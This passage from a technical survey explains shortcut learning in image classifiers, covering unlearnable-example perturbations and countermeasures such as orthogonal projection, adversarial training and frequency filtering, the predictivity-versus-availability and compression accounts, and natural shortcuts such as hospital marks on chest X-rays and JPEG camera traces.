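When the images are compressed at quality 10, every perturbed dataset gives at least 74% accuracy, compared with 83.90% for clean images. The perturbed images evidently contained plenty of information about the objects. Liu and colleagues accept that perturbed images inevitably preserve their visual features, so models will always have some way to learn from them.

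### Removing the directions a linear model uses

Orthogonal projection doesn't require a guess about colour or detail, because it finds the suspect property by fitting a linear model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed it in 2023:

1. Fit a linear model to the perturbed images and their labels for 20 passes through the data. It has ten lists of 3,072 weights, one for each class, which form the columns of a matrix W.
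2. Find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the ten lists. These are the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Replace each picture x with x − QQᵀx, which subtracts the part of the picture that lies along those directions.
4. Train the network on the resulting pictures.

Suppose a picture had only two pixel values, 5 and 10, and the linear model used the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times the direction from the picture leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose weighted sum is zero. Doing this for every picture, using its own weighted sum, makes all the sums zero, so the feature the linear model found no longer differs between classes.

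The projection removes at most ten of 3,072 dimensions, but clean images also lose something. A linear model fitted to them has weights that look like blurry versions of the classes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared projection with adversarial training, again measuring accuracy on clean test images in per cent:

| Training images | No countermeasure | Projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
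| Clean | 94.37 | 90.16 | 87.16 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | 86.36 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 85.56 |
| Synthetic blocks | 25.75 | 87.99 | 86.18 |
| One pixel per class | 15.35 | 87.94 | 11.77 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 82.21 | 84.85 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 85.64 |
| One pixel plus error-minimising noise | 20.11 | 39.43 | 12.22 |
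| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 25.83 | 87.07 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 7.96 | 14.74 | 85.32 |
| Autoregressive patterns | 13.77 | 13.03 | 84.09 |

Projection works very well on class-wise patterns, because ten directions are enough to describe ten patterns. With the one-pixel shortcut, the linear model's weights identify the planted pixel. Projection doesn't work on autoregressive patterns, which are not linearly separable.

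How well a linear model fits the perturbed images is a poor guide to whether the shortcut lies in the directions the model finds. A linear model can perfectly fit images with sample-wise error-minimising noise, but removing its directions restores accuracy only to 65.17%. It fits fewer than a third of the NTGA images, yet removing its directions restores accuracy to 82.21%.

Projection removes most of the effect of a pixel or error-minimising noise when either is planted alone, but it works less well when both are present. One possible reason is that the linear model needs only one direction per class, so it can use a mixture of the two. Removing that mixture leaves other combinations of pixel and noise that still predict the class. If this is the reason, fitting a second linear model to the projected pictures and removing its directions too should raise accuracy further.

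### Training against small changes

Adversarial training changes the pictures during training. At each step, it searches for a small change to each picture that raises the loss, and then trains the network on the changed picture. If δ_i is the planted perturbation and η_i the change found in training, the aim is to find weights that minimise

the sum over training images of max ℓ(f(x_i + δ_i + η_i), y_i),

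where the maximum is over all η_i whose entries lie between −ε and ε. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and three steps of search.

When no entry of δ_i exceeds ε, one permitted change is η_i = −δ_i, which restores the clean picture. The maximum can't be smaller than the loss at this point, so

max ℓ(f(x_i + δ_i + η_i), y_i) ≥ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

A network with a low worst-case loss on the perturbed images must therefore also have a low loss on the clean versions, even though it is never trained on them. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because a three-step search may miss the change that raises the loss most.

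Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 84% and 87% for every perturbation in the table except the two that include a planted pixel. The same training on clean images gives 87.16%, so most of the remaining gap to 94.37% comes from adversarial training itself. Accuracy also recovered for robust error-minimising noise, which its designers had optimised to survive adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute their success against this noise to different training settings.

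As in the earlier one-pixel experiments, the change to the planted pixel is too large for the training to cancel. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change to any pixel value in images with the one-pixel shortcut averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a training budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. The pixel therefore remains a reliable cue, while the training makes subtler features of the object less reliable. This may be why accuracy falls further, from 15.35% to 11.77%.

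Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, works much better against the one-pixel shortcut. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raises accuracy from 15.56% to 61.68%. If the square covers the planted pixel, the picture is effectively clean apart from the missing piece, and a few clean pictures are enough to prevent a collapse in accuracy. Cutout does little against error-minimising noise, because the noise remains in the rest of the picture.

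Cancelling the pattern cannot fully explain why adversarial training works. When Liu and colleagues used a training budget of only 2/255 against their own perturbations, which can reach 8/255, accuracy was 78.15%, compared with 88.31% for clean images. A change of 2/255 can shrink the largest entries by only a quarter, so much of the pattern must have remained. Perhaps the search for harmful changes also keeps the training loss from approaching zero, so training continues to update the weights that respond to the object even though the pattern still predicts the label.

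### A different blur for each class

CUDA, a convolution-based method, blurs pictures rather than adding a pattern to them. It draws a random blur filter for each class and applies it to every training picture of that class, so frogs might be slightly smeared in one way and trucks in another. A perturbed picture is k_y * x, where x is the original picture, k_y is the small blur filter for class y, and * means sliding the filter across the picture. The change to a pixel depends on its surroundings and is largest near edges.

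Kim and Sandoval-Segura confirmed that a ResNet-18 trained on such pictures relies on the blur. Its accuracy on test pictures was 93.17% when each picture had the blur of its own class, and 6.38% when each had the blur of the next class. The shortcut depends on large changes. The blur's average change has a length of 6.63, while the noise patterns they measured had lengths of at most 1.72. When Liu and colleagues limited the blur's changes to 8/255 per pixel value, accuracy on clean images was 87.45%, close to the 91.45% for clean training data.

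Sharpening seems the obvious way to reverse a blur. Kim and Sandoval-Segura used a filter that multiplies a pixel by 2.5 and subtracts 0.375 times each of its four neighbours. However, applying a fixed sharpening filter s to a blurred picture gives

s * (k_y * x) = (s * k_y) * x.

This is the original picture with a different filter, and the filter still identifies the class. They therefore also tried random sharpening, with slightly different numbers for each picture, and frequency filtering, which discards the finest waves. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was:

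| Treatment of the blurred training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.25% |
| Fixed sharpening | 26.48% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48% |
| Adversarial training | 44.40% |
| Fixed sharpening and frequency filtering | 72.60% |
| Random sharpening and frequency filtering | 78.53% |

Training on clean images gives 94.34% accuracy. Kim and Sandoval-Segura designed random sharpening to break the link between blur and label, but randomising the sharpening adds only six percentage points to the accuracy reached with fixed sharpening and filtering together.

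The jump from 37.48% to 72.60% is the most interesting result, because fixed sharpening destroys hardly any information. It multiplies the strength of each wave by a known factor between 1 and 4, so dividing by that factor would undo it. Apart from values cut off at the limits of the brightness range and small effects at the borders, the sharpened and filtered pictures contain as much information about the blur as pictures that were only filtered, so the blur must still predict the label about as well as before. Sharpening therefore seems to have changed how easy the features are to learn, perhaps by strengthening the outlines of objects. A countermeasure can thus restore accuracy without removing the shortcut from the images.

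On 100 classes of ImageNet, filtering alone raised accuracy from 2.68% to 40.84%, and adding random sharpening raised it to 43.08%. This is still far below the 81.76% for clean images. However, the filtering kept only the coarsest 5% of the waves, which must also have removed details that help identify the objects, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the network still used the blur.

### Patterns at every frequency

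Cai and colleagues used a similar filter, which removes all frequencies above half the maximum, to test whether earlier perturbations depend on fine detail. With clean images, filtering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.66% to 90.41%. It raised accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16% with synthetic blocks, and from 16.42% to 23.56% with error-minimising noise.

They conclude that existing perturbations work predominantly through high frequencies. This is too strong for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, which still works without them. That finding and the greyscale result suggest that this noise consists mainly of coarse colour differences. The synthetic blocks are more puzzling, because a pattern of random 8-by-8 blocks has about nine tenths of its energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) in the frequencies that the filter keeps. If removing the other tenth restores so much accuracy, the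 network may have relied on the sharp borders between blocks.

The method in *FUSE*, short for full-spectrum unlearnable examples via spectral equalization, spreads a perturbation over all frequencies. A generator network produces the perturbations, with three additions to the usual goal of making the images easy to classify:

- At each training step, the method removes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed picture. What remains must still be easy for a stand-in network to classify.
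- A reward for entropy discourages the generator from concentrating the perturbation's energy in a few frequencies. If P(u, v) is the share of energy at frequency (u, v), the entropy is −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v), which is largest when all the shares are equal.
- A further term pushes the stand-in network to give the same answer to the coarse part of a picture as to the fine part.

With these perturbations, accuracy was 9.41% without the filter and 10.13% with it. When Cai and colleagues left out the random removal of bands, accuracy was 11.13% without the filter and 57.35% with it. The generator therefore tends to put the useful signal in fine detail unless something prevents it. Networks will also use a signal in coarse waves, so a planted feature doesn't have to be fine-grained for a network to prefer it to the object.

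The new perturbations also withstand other treatments, though not completely. With the filter and JPEG compression at quality 10, accuracy was 54.56%, compared with 82.24% for clean images. With orthogonal projection, it was 10.50%.

Adversarial training left test accuracy at 10.80%, which is hard to reconcile with the inequality above because no entry of these perturbations exceeds 8/255. If the training budget was at least that large, a network with a low worst-case loss would have to classify the clean training images correctly, and would presumably do well on test images too. The training budget may therefore have been smaller, the search may have missed the change that removes the pattern, or the network may never have fitted its training images under attack. In any of these cases, the result would show a limit of that training run, not that the object had become unlearnable.

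### Networks that start from clean images

Pretraining on clean images does not alter the planted pattern, which still predicts the label perfectly. Any recovery must therefore come from changes to the network rather than to the images. For example, pretraining on ImageNet partly protected ResNet-18 from error-minimising noise.

In *When Priors Backfire*, accuracy also depended on the pretraining dataset. With error-minimising noise, it was 48.58% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, but 28.33% after pretraining on SVHN, which contains house numbers. With synthetic blocks, the figures were 60.64% and 38.53%. Features useful for the new task therefore seem to help more than merely starting from trained weights, although pretraining on house numbers may also be worse preparation for clean CIFAR-10.

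The weights of the pretrained network moved about as far on images with error-minimising noise as on clean images, and much further than those of a network trained on the noisy images from scratch. Training and test accuracy also rose together. This suggests that the pretrained network got better at recognising objects during training, and didn't just retain what it had learned in pretraining.

The outcome also depends on the perturbation and the network. Perturbations from a method based on game theory limited a pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17% accuracy, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%.

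Freezing some of the pretrained layers gives a more precise test, because it limits which new features the network can build. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, divided a pretrained ResNet-18 into four blocks of layers and froze different blocks. With autoregressive patterns, accuracy was 79.27% with the first two blocks frozen, 12.41% with the last two frozen, and 33.61% with only the first frozen. With clean images, accuracy was above 90% in both two-block cases.

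The small filters that detect autoregressive patterns are easiest to build in the early layers. If those layers are frozen, the network has to rely on filters that suit natural pictures, but if only the late layers are frozen, it can still learn the matching filters and pass their output on. Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that pretrained early layers respond mostly to the coarse structure of natural pictures and filter out the finer detail, where most perturbations are relatively strong.

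As evidence, they report a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the values that early frozen layers compute from a clean picture and from its perturbed version. This alone doesn't show any filtering, because the similarity is already about 0.99 before the first layer for a typical CIFAR-10 picture, with content of length 14 and a perpendicular pattern of length 1.74. They also report a more informative measure, the size of the change in a layer's values divided by the size of the values themselves. This ratio grows with depth in networks trained from scratch but remains much smaller in pretrained networks with frozen early layers.

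A data owner can partly get around this filter. Wang and colleagues designed perturbations that keep early-layer statistics close to those for clean images, so their effect appears mostly in later layers. On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet with frozen early layers, these perturbations reduced accuracy to 32.96%, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for seven older methods. A planted feature can therefore still compete with the object, but only if the network's existing filters respond to it.

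Cai and colleagues tested a case in which the model had learned even more about the objects before it saw the shortcut. They took CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures paired with text, and retrained only the last parts of its image network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 79.21% to 90.52% after training on clean images, and to 86.24% after training on images with full-spectrum perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with the same perturbations reached only 9.41%.

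## Shortcuts that predict imperfectly, planted and natural

A network can rely on a perfect planted pattern without losing any training accuracy. Relying on a natural shortcut usually means getting some examples wrong. Grass is easy to detect, but some cows stand on beaches, and a network that relies on grass misclassifies them. Shah and colleagues showed that a network may rely on a feature despite such errors, using a noisy linear feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels. To find out when this happens, researchers need to vary how easy a feature is to learn separately from how reliably it predicts the label.

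### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data for this purpose. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it alone indicates the correct class. Its availability is whatever makes a network use it more than its statistical value would justify. To keep the definition of availability from being circular, they chose in advance two properties they expected to increase it, then tested whether those properties did.

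Each example has a shortcut feature and a core feature, and they generate it as follows:

1. Pick the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature, from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ_s × y and μ_c × y. The sign of each number is that feature's guess at the label. A mean of 1.28 makes the guess right 90% of the time, and a mean of 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time. Within each class the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6, so the features tend to be wrong together.
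3. Multiply each number by a strength, α_s or α_c, and place it along its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. The network receives only the sum, x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c, where w_s and w_c are the two directions.

The first property, amplification, is the strength of a feature. Making the shortcut 64 times stronger doesn't change the sign of z_s, so its predictivity stays the same. The second property, nesting, means passing a feature through random nonlinear layers before the sum, so that a network has to undo them to recover the feature.

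Some reliance on the shortcut is correct here, because both features carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with an ideal classifier. For data like these, the ideal is a weighted sum of the two features, which the standard method of linear discriminant analysis can find. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, the ideal gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. If the shortcut were right only 78% of the time, its ideal weight would be about zero, because it would add almost nothing to the information in the core feature.

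They then test the trained network on 900 inputs that combine 30 values of z_s with 30 values of z_c. With answers written as +1 or −1, the network's reliance on the shortcut is

|average of answer × sign(z_s)| − |average of answer × sign(z_c)|.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

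An eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples preferred the stronger feature when both had a predictivity of 90%. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues report a bias toward the shortcut of 0.53 for one network they show in detail. This bias grew with the number of layers. Networks also preferred a feature with little nesting to a deeply nested one.

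Linear models had almost no bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create one. In the earlier worked example, a linear model got nine tenths of its score from a feature three times as strong as the other. Both features in that example matched every label, so many weightings fitted the data and the course of training determined which one the model learned. Here neither feature predicts every label, and only one weighting minimises the squared error that Hermann and colleagues used as the loss. Making a feature 64 times larger just makes its best weight 64 times smaller. Their linear models also had no noise inputs with which to memorise the exceptions, unlike the linear model of Puli and colleagues, which relied heavily on a shortcut.

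A proof based on the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel supports this difference for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Amplification has no effect if the units are linear, but a network of ReLU units leans towards the amplified feature whenever that feature has the larger α × μ. By this rule, a strength ratio of only 1.24 would bias the network towards the 85% feature. However, the proof gives the direction of the bias, not its size. It also uses approximations under which the two features differ only from the ninth derivative on, so small changes in strength would have a tiny effect.

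### Larger backgrounds, smaller birds

One obvious way to amplify a feature in a picture is to make it larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in each picture and used the colour of each shape as a feature. ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape when both were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large as the square, it favoured the circle even if the square predicted the label better. A background usually covers far more of a photograph than the animal does, which may help explain why networks use backgrounds so readily.

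They tested this on images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, using 1,200 training images. The bird's type matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an ideal classifier. The same happened with celebrity faces labelled "attractive" or not, where smiling was the other feature.

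The networks also relied more on the background when the bird was small and when the background was complete, in colour, sharp and free of noise. Enlarging the bird makes the core feature more prominent and also covers more of the background, so either change could explain the effect of bird size. Turning only the background grey, or cutting pieces out of it, leaves the bird unchanged, so those results are better evidence that the background's own properties affect reliance. Changing the images in these ways also affected a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, except for a new last layer.

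On photographs, the comparison with an ideal classifier is a little unfair to the network, because the ideal classifier is given the type of bird in each picture, while the network has to learn to recognise it from about a thousand images. Some of the network's excess reliance on the background may be reasonable given too few examples of birds.

Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate outside artificial data. Lim and colleagues found that the measured availability of a shortcut label rose when that label agreed more often with the true one. In a network trained on the bird photographs without pretraining, most of the landbirds formed a second shortcut, and the availability measure did not detect the shortcut that the network learned later.

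### Paying for the rule and for its mistakes

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the trade between ease and accuracy as a matter of cost. Imagine someone who has the training images and their labels, and wants to send the labels to a person who has only the images. The sender first describes a rule for guessing the labels, then sends whatever information is needed to correct the guesses. For N images, the total length of the message in bits is

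(length of the rule) + N × (average of −log₂ of the probability the rule gives to the correct label).

The sender transmits the rule once, plus corrections for its errors across all the images. A short, crude rule therefore gives the shortest total message for a small collection, while a longer, more accurate rule does so for a large one. The account's central claim is that neural networks select features as if they were minimising this total length.

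As an illustration, suppose there are two classes and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Correcting its errors costs

−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits per image.

If the core rule makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper choice after 10,000/0.286, or about 34,900 images. The point at which the choice changes depends heavily on how reliable the shortcut is:

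| Shortcut is right | Cost of its errors per image | Core rule is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.811 bits | 12,300 images |
| 95% | 0.286 bits | 34,900 images |
| 99% | 0.081 bits | 124,000 images |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 877,000 images |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

If the shortcut is never wrong, adding the core rule never shortens the total description of the labels, however much data of the same kind is added. Clean images, which lack the shortcut, can change this. Suppose a planted pattern identifies ten classes perfectly but is missing from some images. Without the core rule, encoding the class of each clean image takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the core rule takes 10,000 bits to describe (an invented figure), including it would shorten the total description after about 3,000 clean images, no matter how many perturbed ones there were. This fits the rapid recovery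 when a tenth of CIFAR-10 is clean.

To apply the account to a real network, we need to know the length of a rule. Marty and colleagues estimate this length by shuffling every feature except one, training networks on more and more examples, and adding up how much worse the early networks predict new labels than the final one does. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Like the parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues, this estimate allows a prediction in advance but depends on the type of network.

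They tested the predictions on coloured handwritten digits, using a small fully connected network that had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In one setting, the digit always determined the label, and the colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on many. Across many settings, the predicted and observed training set sizes at which the preference changed had a correlation of 0.976. The networks' preference changed gradually, whereas the ideal sender switches all at once because the theory only considers rules that each use one type of feature.

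More training data can also make a network rely more on a shortcut. In another setting, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit. Green went with the label "low" in half of the images and "high" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A column of pixels at the right edge indicated which half an image came from, but each half had 50 different versions of this mark. A network that learned all 100 marks could combine them with colour to predict every label. The networks relied mainly on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but with more data they learned the marks, which would not work on images from a new source.

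This account is incomplete because the usual training loss penalises errors on the training images, and perhaps large weights, but not the length of the rule. A big network can also memorise the images on which the shortcut is wrong. In an ideal code, listing those images would take about the same 0.286 bits per image as correcting the errors, but the training loss does not count those bits. Once the network has memorised the exceptions, little error remains to push it towards the core feature. It therefore might not switch to that feature at the illustration's 34,900 images, the point where switching would start to shorten an ideal code.

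### When training time runs out

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adds training time as a factor. Each of his features is a string of bits that indicates the label by whether some hidden half of the string has an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings are harder to learn, so their length controls availability. The share of flipped labels sets the predictivity.

He paired an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits that was right between 50% and 100% of the time. With 80,000 or more training examples, a plain fully connected network and a transformer both learned to use the better feature in every case, as the compression account would predict.

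But the transformer had more training steps when it had more data. With a fixed number of steps, extra examples could lower accuracy. For a single, perfectly predictive 18-bit feature, a transformer trained for 10,000 steps reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000. With 80,000 examples, it was right on only 50.6% of its training examples, so it had not learned the feature at all. When Paren gave it ten times as many steps, accuracy was 100%. A network that ignores a difficult core feature may therefore need more training rather than more data, and the message length alone is not enough to determine which.

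Several weak features can also keep a network from using a strong one. In another test, five short features each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, while a longer sixth was always correct. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the sixth feature once it had 10 bits or more, unless the weak ones were only 2 bits long. Paren attributes this to a lack of data. The networks must have memorised much of the training set, since the weak features could not have produced such a close fit.

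### Grass and hospital marks

The standard natural example is the cow on grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network failed to recognise cows in unexpected places such as a beach, and other work in which a network reported grazing sheep on a green hillside with no animals. They also warn that very large datasets still contain opportunities for shortcuts. This is compatible with the compression account, because cows still stand on grass in a larger set of photographs. The larger set also contains more cows elsewhere, which increases the total penalty for misclassifying them.

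Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shortcut with more serious consequences, the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of a scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

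They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the scans from Mount Sinai and NIH by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on scans from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

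The shortcut mainly inflated the first figure, 0.931, because the network could distinguish between hospitals as well as between patients. Training on both hospitals did not make the network worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, while networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.756 and 0.725.

To see what the shortcut does, Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. The overall rate was always 5%:

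| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score on new scans from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the difference between the hospitals grew, the network did better on their own scans and worse on scans from elsewhere. The decline elsewhere is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

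Even in the most unequal groups, nine out of ten scans from the worse-affected hospital showed no pneumonia, so the best yes-or-no guess is always no, whichever hospital a scan came from. Knowing the hospital therefore adds no predictivity, measured as the share of correct guesses, yet it changes the probability of pneumonia almost a hundredfold. Like the marks at the edge of the coloured digits, the hospital also provides information that the lungs in the picture may not. Training on more scans from the same hospitals would not make that information less useful to the network.

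### Traces of the camera

Natural shortcuts can be as hard to see as the perturbations in unlearnable datasets. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixel values. For example, photographers use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, so the lens is a clue to the subject.

They found that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet retained traces of how a picture had been taken or processed. A linear model fitted to the frozen network's output identified which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had in 37.3% of cases and which of nine manufacturers had made the camera in 23.8%, where guessing would give about 17% and 11%. The traces also affected recognition. When they classified each picture by the reference pictures most similar to it, accuracy changed by 2.7 percentage points depending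 on whether its compression matched that of the reference pictures in the correct class or in the other classes.

To explain this, Stojnić and colleagues measured how strongly JPEG settings are associated with the labels, using Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but this comparison is weak because the datasets also differ in size and content. With these numbers of classes and images, chance alone would give values of roughly 0.03 and 0.04 even if the settings and labels were unrelated, so the real associations are probably weaker than they look unless the researchers corrected for this.

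Their controlled experiment is much stronger. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed each image with its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a random one. As p rose, the trained networks carried more information about the JPEG setting, and their recognition depended more on it. At high values of p, accuracy fell clearly on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set.

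This shortcut is imperfect even when p is 100%, because about 45 classes share each setting. The setting narrows the choice, but the network still needs the object to identify the class. Networks trained with the JPEG shortcut also became better at revealing traces that nobody had planted, namely those of resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, which suggests that they had become more sensitive to fine traces in general. Tying whole classes to a setting had a stronger effect than tying part of every class, much as a planted pattern does most harm to a class with no clean images.

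Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from a large web collection. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and chose the images so that the association between camera settings and topics was stronger than usual, as usual or weaker (Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166). Camera traces interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and these networks also had the lowest recognition accuracy. How well the camera settings could be read from the networks did not clearly follow the strength of the association.

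Correlation may not be the only reason a network encodes the JPEG setting. With p at zero, one could hardly read the setting from the network, but random recompression also works as data augmentation and teaches a network to ignore the setting. In a different test, Stojnić and colleagues trained on artificially generated pictures that all had the same JPEG setting, so the setting could not predict anything. The linear model still identified it in 29.9% of cases. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training photographs. Another possible explanation is that networks encode compression to some extent unless trained to ignore it.

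Training with blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion reduced the effect of JPEG on recognition from 2.7 to 1.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%. It also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. That gain may not come from ignoring camera traces, because greyscale pictures are more like sketches than colour ones are.

### Whether planted shortcuts are a fair model of natural ones

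The case for comparing planted and natural shortcuts is that, with both, networks favour features that are easy to extract, even when this lowers accuracy somewhat, and fail when those features are missing. The JPEG experiment puts the two kinds on a single scale. Ordinary ImageNet falls between no correlation and p = 20%, and sensitivity rises steadily as p increases further. Planting also lets the experimenter change one correlation without changing the objects.

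One objection is that nearly all natural shortcuts sometimes fail, which affects what a network learns as well as the size of the effect. When the training set contains exceptions, learning the core feature can reduce training error. Kirichenko and colleagues could recover good bird classifiers by retraining the last layer, but found no sign that a network had learned about cars and trucks when a digit always predicted the label. The planted case can therefore badly mislead anyone who wants to know what a network trained on natural data has learned. It also gives the wrong impression of how such a network fails. Training on unlearnable data reduces accuracy on clean images to around 10%, while a network that relies on grass to recognise cows still does well on average and fails on the few cows that aren't on grass.

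Natural shortcuts can also be more informative than a planted square, which repeats what the object already shows. A hospital's mark on an X-ray adds information about the patient that may be missing from the lungs, so even a network that reads X-rays perfectly well could make better predictions by using it.

Planted shortcuts also differ from natural ones because researchers search for patterns that networks find easy, and no one chose grass this way. Natural shortcuts are not necessarily much harder to learn, though, because a large dataset contains many accidental correlations and training picks out those that the network can use easily. The known natural shortcuts are also not a random sample, since researchers tend to hear about one only after some network has used it.

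In the hospital experiment, Zech and colleagues planted a correlation by dividing the cases artificially between the hospitals, but they added no feature to the scans. The marks were already there, and nobody had made them easy to detect. The network still used them more as they became more informative, which suggests that the preference for easy features is not just a product of patterns built to exploit it. A planted pattern that predicts the label perfectly is better seen as the extreme case, with none of the exceptions that would normally limit this preference.
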